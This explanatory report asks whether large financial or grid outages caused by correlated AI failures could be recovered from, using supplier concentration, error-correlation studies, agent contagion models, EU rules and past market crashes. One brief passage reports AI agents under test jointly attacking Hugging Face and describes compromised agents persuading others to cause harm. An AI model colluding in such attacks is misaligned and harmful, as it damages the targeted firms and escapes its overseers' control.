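# Would a large financial or infrastructure outage caused by correlated AI failures be recoverable?

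## What would such an outage be, and what would count as recovery?

Banks, stock exchanges, cloud companies and electricity utilities use AI systems for more and more of their work, and many of those systems come from the same few suppliers. A single fault could therefore stop or distort services at many organisations at once. Engineers, economists and bank supervisors know a good deal about how services recover from market crashes, blackouts and bad software updates, but much less about recovery from breakdowns that start in AI systems, because there have been few to study.

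Suppose that on a Tuesday morning a software company updates a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other firms build their own applications. Ten banks use the model to screen payments for fraud, and a grid operator uses it to forecast electricity demand. A date-handling error in the update makes the model treat that Tuesday as a public holiday. Ordinary wage and rent payments look unusual for a holiday, so the banks' screening software blocks most of them. The grid operator's forecast is too low, so too few power stations are ready when offices and factories open. By mid-morning the operator has to cut power to several districts to keep the rest of the grid running.

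Each of these is an outage, the loss of a service that people or firms depend on. Together they form a correlated failure, meaning that separate systems fail together more often than they would by chance. Suppose that each of the ten banks has a 1% chance of a payments failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. If all ten banks install the same update, and it has a 1% chance of being bad enough to stop payments, the chance that they all fail together is one in a hundred. The update is then the common cause, meaning one fault, input or supplier that makes several systems fail at once. Monoculture is the reliance of many organisations on the same or very similar models, data or software.

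The outage can also spread to firms that never installed the update. If one of the districts without power contains an eleventh bank's data centre, that bank's card payments stop and its customers queue at cash machines. People who see the queues then withdraw money from their own banks. This is a cascade, in which each failure raises the load or risk on other parts until they fail too. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), describes the same route, in which a failed AI system in the energy grid or a telecom network paralyses digital payments and trading platforms and turns a technical fault into a financial crisis. The paper presents this as a possibility and cites no case. The difference between common cause and cascade matters for repair, because a rollback,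 which returns a system to its previous version, would fix the screening at the ten banks but would not restore power to the eleventh bank's data centre.

Economists call the danger of such chains systemic risk, but they define it differently. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects the main definitions. Kaufman and Scott define it as the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than just its parts. Schwarcz emphasizes the chain, in which one event sets off successive losses from institution to institution. If ten banks blocked payments for an hour while payments in general still flowed, this would probably not be a systemic event under Kaufman and Scott's definition. Under Schwarcz's, the main concern would be losses spreading to an eleventh bank. Hacker and colleagues draw four criteria from these and other definitions: the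 scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, complexity that lets failures spread, and potential irreversibility. On this view, whether the damage can be reversed is part of what makes a risk systemic.

Cecchetti and colleagues name five sources of this risk in finance. Firms may owe money immediately but hold assets that sell slowly (liquidity mismatch), hold the same risks as each other (common exposures), depend on each other (interconnectedness), provide a service nobody else can take over (lack of substitutability), or invest with borrowed money (leverage). The holiday error involves a common exposure, because ten banks use the same model. Whether it ends in a crisis depends on the other four sources, which have little to do with AI.

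### The recovery curve

We can plot an outage as a curve of service level over time, where 100% is the level on a normal day. The curve falls, stays low while staff look for the cause, and then climbs back.

In this example, the largest of the ten banks normally handles a million payments an hour, day and night. The update goes live at 08:40. For twenty minutes payments still go out, but the software wrongly marks many of them as refused in the bank's ledger. At 09:00 the blocking starts. By 09:30 service has fallen to 20%, and it stays there until 13:00, when engineers complete the rollback. Service then climbs steadily and reaches 100% at 17:00.

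Restoration is when the interrupted service works again, here 17:00. The recovery time runs from the start of the outage to restoration, here eight hours, and supervisors limit it for some important services. The recovery point is the last moment for which correct data survive, here 08:40, and staff must rebuild the records after it. If the payments that got through after 09:00 took a fallback route with its own clean log, staff only have to rebuild the records for the twenty minutes before 09:00, which cover about 330,000 payments. The two measures can vary independently, so one bank might be back in ten minutes with a week of wrong entries in its books, while another is down for three days and loses no data.

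The area between the curve and the 100% line is the service lost. In the example it equals 4.6 hours of normal business (0.2 from the fall, 2.8 from the low stretch and 1.6 from the climb), or 4.6 million payments. If customers resubmit them all and the bank can run at 120% of its normal load, it can clear 200,000 of the backlog an hour, which takes another 23 hours, until Wednesday at 16:00. With only 5% spare capacity, it would take 92 hours, nearly four days. In either case, the bank's status page would show green from Tuesday afternoon, before the backlog had cleared.

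Full recovery means restoration plus cleared backlogs, correct records, absorbed losses and regained trust. A correlated failure differs most from an ordinary one in how hard it is to correct the records. A bank that has lost twenty minutes of entries would normally rebuild them from the books of the banks on the other side of each payment. If nine of those banks ran the same update that morning, their books may be missing the same entries. Losses are absorbed when somebody (the bank, an insurer, the software company, the state) has paid for the late wages and penalty fees and is still solvent afterwards. Trust can't be measured directly, but withdrawals in the following weeks are a rough substitute.

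### Three grades of recovery

The word "recoverable" covers outcomes that few people would want to put together, so it is worth splitting into three grades:

- Restored with losses absorbed. Service returns within days, the records come out right, and those who bear the losses can carry them. The Tuesday outage ends here if the banks reconstruct the 330,000 entries and refund the fees.
- Restored with lasting losses. Service returns, but some of the damage stays. Some of the entries prove impossible to rebuild, for instance, or small firms that could not pay wages have closed, or a bank has failed after its depositors left.
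- Not restored. The service does not come back, or stays away for so many years that people have had to arrange their lives and businesses without it.

These grades apply to the service society depends on, not to any single firm. One bank can close for good even if payments as a whole are back by the evening. Some outages would not fit any grade exactly, such as one in which the payment system returned after five weeks with perfect records. In practice, though, five weeks without payments would bankrupt enough firms to put that outage under lasting losses.

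Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, which the Commission reproduces on its page *Article 3*, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results. The one that concerns infrastructure is "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", so a serious disruption that can be reversed does not meet that criterion. The other three are death or serious harm to health, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

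The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of "serious" and "irreversible" disruption. The threshold for "serious" is fairly low, since disruption of social and economic activities can be enough. "Irreversible" is harder to meet. The Commission considers whether physical infrastructure must be rebuilt, whether specialised equipment that is not readily available has been destroyed, whether essential records, such as financial transactions, cannot be reliably reconstructed, and whether a critical node, such as a power substation, is out of action and will take years to replace.

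So if card payments failed across a continent for a day and a clean rollback then restored them, the outage would fall outside the infrastructure clause, however many people it affected. It might still qualify under another clause if someone died or property was damaged. The legal test only partly matches the distinction between absorbed and lasting losses. The loss of transaction records that nobody can rebuild is irreversible in the Commission's sense, even after service returns. A wave of bankruptcies is a lasting loss but matches nothing on the Commission's list, though the list only names aspects to consider. A burnt-out transformer could count as irreversible even if the operator reroutes the power and restores supply the same evening.

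The reporting deadline makes the test harder to apply. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report an irreversible disruption within two days of learning of it, compared with fifteen for most other serious incidents. Two days after the holiday error, staff would still be comparing ledgers, and nobody would know whether the missing entries were permanently lost. The draft asks for an initial report in that situation. Reversible outages may still have to be reported under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law, which requires essential firms to report any incident that causes severe operational disruption. The OECD, whose definitions the draft also cites, counts any AI-caused disruption of critical infrastructure as an "AI incident" and uses irreversibility only to define the serious ones.

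Article 3(65) of the Act separately defines systemic risk and ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues object that this could leave out smaller AI systems that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure. The objection seems right for outages, because a simple forecasting program that every grid operator in a region relies on could cause as much disruption as one of the most advanced models.

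### What AI does today, and how much of it acts alone

In the invented case, the screening software blocks payments without a person approving the decision first. How common such arrangements are depends heavily on how one defines them.

Some use of AI is now normal in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey of AI use with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In that survey, 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The figure was 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% in 2022. Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some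 level.

Much of this AI use is office work. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of firms had at least a pilot in process automation, 75% in software engineering and 74% in customer support. The uses closest to the invented case were less common, with fraud detection at 57% and credit risk modelling at 54%. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of European insurers in which half of respondents used AI in non-life business and about a quarter used it in life insurance.

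AI agents, which take actions such as moving money or changing software as well as giving answers, have spread quickly too. In the British survey, 80% of firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed them. Most agents recommend an action, and a person then decides and carries it out. Only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy, and even including planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Financial Times report.

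The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of firms, compared with 2% in the Bank of England's survey. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what "autonomy" means. An agent that closes a customer's ticket without asking anyone has autonomy, but hardly "broad autonomy". The Bank's 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but the two figures aren't comparable. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* explains that the older one was a share of AI use cases, while the newer one is a share of firms. In 2024 another 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, mostly short of full autonomy.

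Low autonomy protects against correlated failure less than it might seem to. If staff at ten banks approve the same wrong recommendation, the failure is as correlated as if no one had reviewed it. Conventional trading algorithms already execute orders thousands of times faster than a person could, and a survey question about agents may not capture them. AI-written software is another route to correlated failure, because a coding tool with no authority to make payments can still introduce an error into a shared payment system. In the Cambridge survey, 42% of firms had fully deployed AI in software engineering, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that the volume and speed of AI-generated code make manual review increasingly ineffective.

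Regulators expect firms to delegate more to AI. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, argues that risk moves from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm as AI goes from recommending to acting. By October, the FCA had noted that agents can already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA wants firms' incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near-misses.

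These surveys have several limits. The British results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and the mix of respondents changed after 2024, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Firms also report on themselves. The share of firms using AI is a poor guide to the share of payments that depend on it. The ten largest respondents account for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, so one of them could matter more than dozens of small lenders. Adoption figures don't measure whether two banks' systems would fail at the same time. The data on shared suppliers come closest, but only indirectly. The numbers also become outdated quickly. In autumn 2025, Cecchetti and colleagues included a table from spring 2023 in which most EU banks neither used AI nor planned to soon, and warned that it was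 unlikely to still be accurate.

The surveys are almost no help for electricity, because their respondents work at financial firms, AI vendors and financial regulators. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a Eurostat figure that 13% of companies outside finance used some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier, but it groups utilities with furniture makers and hotels. We can't tell from any of these numbers how many control rooms would have believed the holiday forecast, or how many have an operator who would have overruled it.

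## Why would separate AI systems fail at the same time?

Separate AI systems can fail at the same time when something connects them, and in practice something usually does. They may depend on the same supplier or cloud, run the same model, run different models trained on the same data, or receive the same misleading input. Even systems with nothing in common can fail together if each one reacts to what the others do. The repair depends on which of these has happened, because a rollback, for example, can't correct a false price feed.

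### How much a small common cause matters

The holiday example compared two extremes, ten banks that fail independently and ten that install the same bad update. Real banks are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each of the ten has an AI system that fails on 0.1% of days, or about once in 2.7 years. If the failures were fully independent, the probability of all ten failing on a given day would be 10^-30.

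Now suppose that 95% of each bank's failures still have causes that affect only that bank, such as a wrong setting or a broken local database, and the other 5% come from a cause that affects all ten at once, such as a fault in their supplier's login service. The shared cause occurs on 5% of 0.1% of days, which is one day in 20,000, or about once in 55 years. Each bank still fails as often as before, so nobody could detect the difference from one bank's records. Reliability engineers call the 5% a beta factor, and they have used beta factors since the 1970s to estimate how often the backup equipment in a nuclear plant fails together.

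The banks could also split themselves between two suppliers, five banks each. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | At least five banks fail together | All ten fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | about once in 11 billion years | 10^-30 a day |
| One supplier causes 5% of each bank's failures | about once in 55 years | about once in 55 years |
| Two independent suppliers, five banks each | about once in 27 years | about once in 1.1 million years |
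| Two suppliers that have a tenth of their failures in common | about once in 29 years | about once in 550 years |

Splitting the ten banks between two suppliers doesn't reduce the total amount of failure, since five banks now fail twice as often as ten did before. But when one supplier fails, half the banks keep working, which helps a lot if they have the capacity to take over some of the others' payments. Most of that gain depends on the two suppliers being independent. If a tenth of their failures come from something they share, such as a cloud data centre, all ten banks fail together about 2,000 times as often as they would with independent suppliers.

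### The same supplier or cloud

Most firms that use a large language model do not run it on their own computers. Their software sends requests over the internet to a supplier, which runs the model in a data centre, often a rented one. If the supplier's network or login system fails, all its customers lose access at the same moment, however good the model is. A faulty update can also reach many customers at once. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks within hours. Firms that all rush to install the same patch run a similar risk.

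A bank may not know which suppliers it shares with other banks. It might buy fraud screening from one vendor and a customer chatbot from another, while both vendors rent the same foundation model or different models that run in the same cloud. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that exposures can run through several layers of clients, which makes them hard to observe in full, and that firms may only discover in a crisis that a service has no substitute. They also note that few new suppliers can enter because building a large language model costs so much, and that customers face significant switching costs. So even a bank that knows it shares a supplier with other banks may not be able to do much about it.

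The Bank of England's 2024 survey gives the most direct figures on concentration. In each category, the three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. This suggests that two banks with different models will often still rely on the same cloud provider. The figures measure how often firms named a supplier, but not how much of their business depends on it.

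The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields rely on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China. It also reports that 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. These percentages are a rough guide to the risk of models failing together, because one country can have many separate developers.

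In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that AI could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. A bank that uses AI to screen payments and a fund that uses it to summarise company reports would not normally count as having a common exposure, but if they rely on the same AI supplier, both lose the service when that supplier stops. The paper also finds that banks are exposed through the companies they deal with, where AI is changing those companies' businesses. It recommends better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

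Some of that data now exists. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms since January 2025 to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. Supervisors use the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on and would struggle to replace, and they published a first list of critical suppliers in November 2025, according to Libnanews' *Banks*. The ECB plans a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud providers as part of its 2027–29 priorities.

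Nobody seems to have measured the beta factor for real banks, but one ECB figure gives a rough idea. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro-zone banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 started at outside providers. If each of those incidents had stopped every bank that used the supplier, the beta factor would be 20%, and our ten banks would fail together about once in 14 years. The true figure is probably well below 20%, since many supplier problems affect only one or a few customers, and a cyber incident may not stop a service for a day, or at all.

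The ECB thinks large suppliers may also improve banks' resilience, because they often have privileged access to the AI models that are best at cyber work and know how to use them. Suppose that moving to such a supplier cuts each bank's failures from 0.1% to 0.03% of days, but half of the remaining failures now hit all ten banks. Each bank would fail less than a third as often, but all ten would fail together about once in 18 years instead of once in 55. Each bank's board would be right to sign the contract, but the payment system as a whole might still be worse off.

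### The same model or the same training data

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes when they get the same input. A bank can fine-tune its copy by training it a little further on the bank's own data, but the copy keeps most of what the original learned, including its blind spots. Separately built models can also resemble each other, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. All of them have trouble with events that aren't in the historical record. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that AI predictions of rare, extreme events can be poor or missing. They also warn that if many firms rely on similar estimates of such risks, news that the estimates were wrong could start a run.

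Software engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make safety-critical systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining their outputs by vote. This works well if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, and Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

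Individually, the programs were reliable: six never failed, and 17 of the other 21 failed in fewer than one case in a thousand. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed on the same input, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

This could happen without the programmers copying from each other, because some inputs are harder than others and different mistakes can show up on the same hard input. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that two programs each fail on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, and both fail together on one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on only one in a million. If unusual days are the hard inputs for AI systems, separately built models should also fail together more often than they would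 if their failures were independent, although language models differ greatly from student programs written in 1986.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at more than 350 language models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a task of matching CVs to jobs. They mainly measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so that two accurate models don't count as correlated just because both are usually right. On one leaderboard this happened 60% of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. The overlap was larger for models that were more accurate, came from the same developer or had the same basic architecture. Kim and colleagues conclude that models' errors are converging as the models improve. They also note that some wrong answers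 are closer to the truth than others, so good models may agree simply because they choose those.

Later work also found high correlations between the errors of different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data left the mean at 0.78. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

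If three forecasters make errors of the same size with correlation r, their average is as good as that of 3 / (1 + 2r) independent forecasters. This is 1.2 forecasters at r = 0.77, and 2.1 at r = 0.2, which is in the human range. So a bank that averages the answers of three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 gets little more than one independent opinion. I would not rely too heavily on the comparison with people, because the human range comes from other research, and an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction.

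*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found weaker correlations when it compared which practical calculation tasks five language models got right. The highest correlation was 0.65, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others. Rounding and arithmetic slips caused most errors in all five models, but Gemini made a larger share of its errors than the others did by choosing the wrong method or assumption.

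A correlation of 0.38 would be very large for rare failures. When two systems each fail on 0.1% of days, the correlation between them nearly equals the chance that one is down given that the other is. At 0.38, a failure at one bank would raise the chance of a failure at the other from 0.1% to 38%. None of these studies measured outages, and we can't assume that their benchmark correlations apply to outages, because test designers choose questions that models often get wrong, while most payments are easy.

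Studies disagree on whether using different suppliers helps. Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models from the same developer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) put language models into simulated markets and found that sharing a provider did not predict the harmful kind of correlation. Two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than two weak ones from the same company. The tasks and measures differ, so both studies could be right. If the newer result holds more widely, a second supplier would protect a bank much better against downtime than against wrong answers. The table's row for two independent suppliers would then be reasonable for a power cut in a data centre but far too optimistic for a misjudgement.

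### Is monoculture worse even when the shared model is better?

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized algorithmic monoculture in 2021. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each ranks candidates with either a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate evaluator. They prove that in some cases each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two together hire weaker candidates than if both had used their own evaluators. The shared algorithm repeats its mistakes at the second firm, where a separate evaluator could have caught a strong candidate whom the first overlooked. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes this as a case where correlated failures can leave society worse off than noisy, independent judges would.

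The same logic applies to payments. Say two banks share a fraud filter that wrongly blocks 1% of honest payments. A customer whose payment is blocked at one bank tries a card from the other and is blocked again, so 1% of customers are unable to pay. If the banks instead had separate filters, each wrongly blocking 5% of honest payments independently, only 0.25% of customers would be unable to pay.

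*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the objections that monoculture shuts the same people out everywhere, that it affects people's agency and their chances to game the system, and that it loses information and reduces experimentation. The paper concludes that some of these objections fail and that none is decisive against monoculture in general. It also warns against relying on the analogy with agriculture, where planting a single crop raises the risk that the whole harvest fails. That warning seems fair for hiring and lending, where the complaint is usually about who gets rejected. But the concern with outages is that systems all fail together, and the common-cause arithmetic already shows that monoculture raises this risk, so we don't need the analogy.

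### Why the same model can behave differently

Banks that share a model rarely use it in the same way. They write different prompts, connect it to different customer records, give it different tasks and set different thresholds for blocking a payment. In the invented holiday error, a bank that always lets through wages from employers it has known for years would have had far fewer problems on Tuesday. Its model would have been just as wrong about the date, but that rule would have stopped the mistake from reaching customers.

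There is some evidence that these choices matter. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made different systems fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how developers adapted the model to each task. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also draws on research into model multiplicity, which finds that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that make conflicting predictions about particular people. Firms could therefore choose different models for these tasks without losing accuracy. Instructions also matter. In Hansen and Lee's (2025) experiment with simulated investors, agents told to maximise profit followed the crowd in some situations where uninstructed agents did not.

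How much protection different prompts and thresholds give depends on where the fault is. Different prompts can't help when the model doesn't answer. Different thresholds help when the model is slightly wrong, but much less when it gives a false answer with high confidence. Banks may also differ less than their separate contracts suggest, if they all keep a vendor's default settings or all tune their systems to satisfy the same regulation. To find out, someone would have to test several banks' complete systems on the same difficult inputs, and I don't know of any published test like that.

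### The same misleading input

Systems can also fail together when none of them has a fault. Suppose five electricity traders and two grid operators each use a different model to predict solar power, but all buy the same weather forecast. If the forecast is for a clear morning and fog arrives instead, all seven models will overestimate solar power, even though each is working as its builders intended.

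Separate trading programs can fail at the same time when they read the same false news. In April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and reported explosions at the White House. American share prices fell within minutes, partly because trading programs read the news automatically. Prices recovered once the agency denied the report.

Using several different models helps only if some of them discount false input. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, adversarial information pushed prices five to seven times as far from their proper value with language models present as with random traders alone. The paper attributes this to the models failing at the same time. Models may also share tendencies that an attacker can exploit. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours on a signal, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, about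 a quarter of their agents' decisions became outright errors, even though the stated probabilities had not changed.

A failure caused by bad input data is hard to repair because there may be no faulty software to roll back. If engineers restore last week's version, it will make the same mistake with the same data. They have to find the false data, cut it off and correct every decision that used it. A system that compares two separate sources before it acts would avoid much of this work, provided the sources don't get their data from the same supplier.

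### Systems that react to one another

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than a million dollars. Two sellers were using simple pricing programs. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, probably because it didn't own the book and planned to buy it from the first seller if anyone ordered. Each round of changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody corrected it. The programs had different authors and rules, and each worked as designed, but they failed together because each based its price on the other's.

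A similar loop could affect payments. If a bank's software detects less money coming in, it may hold back outgoing payments to protect the bank's cash. Other banks then receive less, and their software holds back payments too. Payments slow down across the whole system, even though no supplier has failed and each program's response is sensible for its own bank.

AI agents can also fail together because they exchange messages. One agent's output becomes another's input, so a compromised agent can cause others to do something harmful without breaking into them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

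### A risk that more agents cannot dilute

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) combine several of these routes in one mathematical model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They assume a fleet of agents that share a foundation model. In each round, an agent's harm is the sum of a common shock that hits every agent and the agent's own random mishaps.

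In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the common shock has size 1 and strikes in 3% of rounds. Each agent's own mishaps cause an average harm of 0.15, so the expected harm per agent is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. But a supervisor cares more about bad rounds than average ones, so they look at expected shortfall, the average harm over the worst 5% of rounds.

With a very large fleet, the agents' own mishaps average almost exactly 0.15 in every round, but a shock still adds 1 to the average harm. The 3% of rounds with a shock make up three fifths of the worst 5%. The average harm is 1.15 in those rounds and 0.15 in the other two fifths, so the average over the worst 5% is 0.6 × 1.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.75. In general, if the shock has size M and probability p, the mishaps average μ, and we look at the worst fraction w of rounds (with p no larger than w), the floor is Mp/w + μ.

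The number of agents doesn't appear in that formula. Nagaraj and Lee simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents, and the result settled at 0.752, very close to the predicted floor. Without the common shock, the result falls towards 0.15 as the fleet grows, which is the ordinary benefit of diversification. So adding more agents or banks doesn't protect against a fault in the model they share.

Nagaraj and Lee then consider harm that nobody can undo, such as an irrevocable transfer or a deleted database. If each agent takes the harmful action with a probability of 50% during a shock and 1% otherwise, the floor is about 0.30. Halving the share of agents exposed to the shock, for example by giving a new model version to half of them first, roughly halves the floor, and so does making the agents half as likely to take the action during a shock. Checking the agents' actions afterwards doesn't change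 the floor, but this follows directly from the assumption in their model that checks work only after the action is complete. A bank that holds large transfers for an hour can check them before sending them, which Nagaraj and Lee would count as prevention.

In the model, agents also respond to each other. If each agent passes on a fraction λ of the average harm of its peers, total harm grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.6 this factor is 2.5, and the floor rises from 0.75 to about 1.88. With a fixed λ, the interaction amplifies a common shock but doesn't create one, so without such a shock a large fleet still has no floor above expected loss.

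This changes if agents follow each other more closely when conditions are bad. Nagaraj and Lee give every agent a different model, remove all shared shocks to the agents themselves, and let λ, which measures how closely agents follow each other, rise from 0.1 in normal rounds to 0.6 in the 3% of rounds that are stressed. The average harm in the worst 5% of rounds is then 0.29, compared with an expected 0.17, however large the fleet. Giving each bank its own model does not reduce this gap. Splitting the agents into 16 separate groups that face independent conditions shrinks it from about 0.12 to 0.02, but a market panic would reach all the groups at once. Nagaraj and Lee note that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents follow each other more under stress.

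A fault that spreads from agent to agent dies out if each affected agent affects fewer than one other on average. If each affects two others, the fault can reach about 80% of a large fleet. Dividing the fleet into four sealed groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to 20% of the fleet, but attackers can start in several groups at once. Sealing the computer networks also isn't enough if the agents can still send each other messages. In one example, each compromised agent infects 0.8 others through technical links, too few to sustain an outbreak alone, but persuades another 0.4 through messages. With the combined rate of 1.2, a single outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet.

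All the numbers in the model are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that estimating real ones is the central open problem. The floor exists because they assume a common shock, so we can't use the model to find out whether a particular group of banks faces one or how often it would occur. The experiments on language models provide a little evidence about how strongly a shock would hit separate systems, but almost none about its frequency.

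Even data from a real failure might not show why the systems failed together. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a hidden shared fault, a fault that spreads, and agents that copy each other can all produce the same pattern in aggregate data. An engineer who sees ten banks go down within an hour would need detailed logs from each one to know whether to roll back the model or cut the links between the banks.

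## How have markets and banks recovered from fast crashes and runs?

A market crash can end before anyone knows its cause, because it ends when enough people want to buy. On 6 May 2010, an American futures exchange helped stop a crash by pausing trading for five seconds. Nobody at the exchange knew the cause, and regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. Engineers dealing with ten banks whose systems have failed, however, need to know what went wrong before they can repair it.

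The five episodes in this section lasted between half an hour and a few weeks. Simple trading programs did most of the damage in some, and bank customers withdrawing money with their phones did in another. None started in a foundation model. The episodes are good evidence about how a financial system copes when everyone sells or withdraws at once, whatever the reason, but much weaker evidence about how quickly anyone could repair an AI system.

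### How forced selling feeds on itself

A fund that invests $10 million of its own money and $70 million of borrowed money in shares holds eight dollars of shares for every dollar of its own, a leverage of 8:1. Suppose this is the most its lender allows. If share prices fall by 2%, the fund loses $1.6 million, leaving it with $8.4 million of its own money and $78.4 million of shares. At 8:1 it can hold only $67.2 million of shares, so it has to sell $11.2 million worth, seven times its loss.

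Now suppose several funds own the same shares and all have to sell on the same day. If there are plenty of other buyers, these sales might push prices down by another 1%. Each fund then has to sell a further $4.7 million, which lowers prices by about another 0.4%, and the forced selling shrinks until it stops with prices 3.6% below their starting point. If buyers are scarce, the same initial sales might push prices down by 3%. Each fund then has to sell a further $14.1 million, more than it sold in the first round. When the selling stops, prices have fallen by 15.5% and each fund has $2.2 million left of its $10 million.

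Suppose prices then return to where they began. An investor without debts has lost nothing. The fund gains only $3.2 million on the way up, because it has already sold most of its shares, so it ends with $5.4 million, having lost almost half its money.

### August 2007: different funds with the same shares

Something like this probably happened to American quantitative hedge funds in the week of 6 August 2007. These funds used computer models to rank shares, then bought the high-ranked ones and bet against the low-ranked ones, which in theory left them little exposed to the market's direction. But many of the models relied on similar measures, such as a company's book value relative to its share price, so the funds held similar positions.

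*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) argues that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. This lowered the prices of shares that other funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money and sold too. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week, and Tykhe Capital's largest hedge fund lost about 20% in the first days of August. Few people outside the industry would have noticed, because the S&P 500 index of large American companies ended the week slightly higher.

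Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records, so they inferred the trading from public prices. They simulated portfolios built on five standard measures and looked for unusual behaviour. They found a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one that began when the market opened on 6 August. Losses became much worse on 8 August. Khandani and Lo suspect that short-term traders, who normally buy what others are selling and resell it soon afterwards, began to pull out that day. Many of these traders were hedge funds themselves and had no duty to keep trading.

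On Friday 10 August, all five simulated portfolios rebounded, and by the close they had recovered nearly all of the week's losses. No exchange had halted trading and no central bank had lent the funds money. Khandani and Lo suggest that the original seller had finished selling and that the prices had attracted new buyers. A portfolio that on 8 August bought the shares that had just fallen, and bet against those that had just risen, gained 8.2% in five days without extra borrowing. On the following Monday, Goldman Sachs and several outside investors put $3 billion into its damaged fund.

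Many funds missed the rebound. Khandani and Lo estimate that a fund with 8:1 leverage and a portfolio built on book value would have lost 24% between 1 and 7 August, and would probably have cut its holdings by then. Several fund management firms collapsed. Khandani and Lo stress that their account of the causes is speculative, but the losses and the rebound are much more certain because they show up directly in prices.

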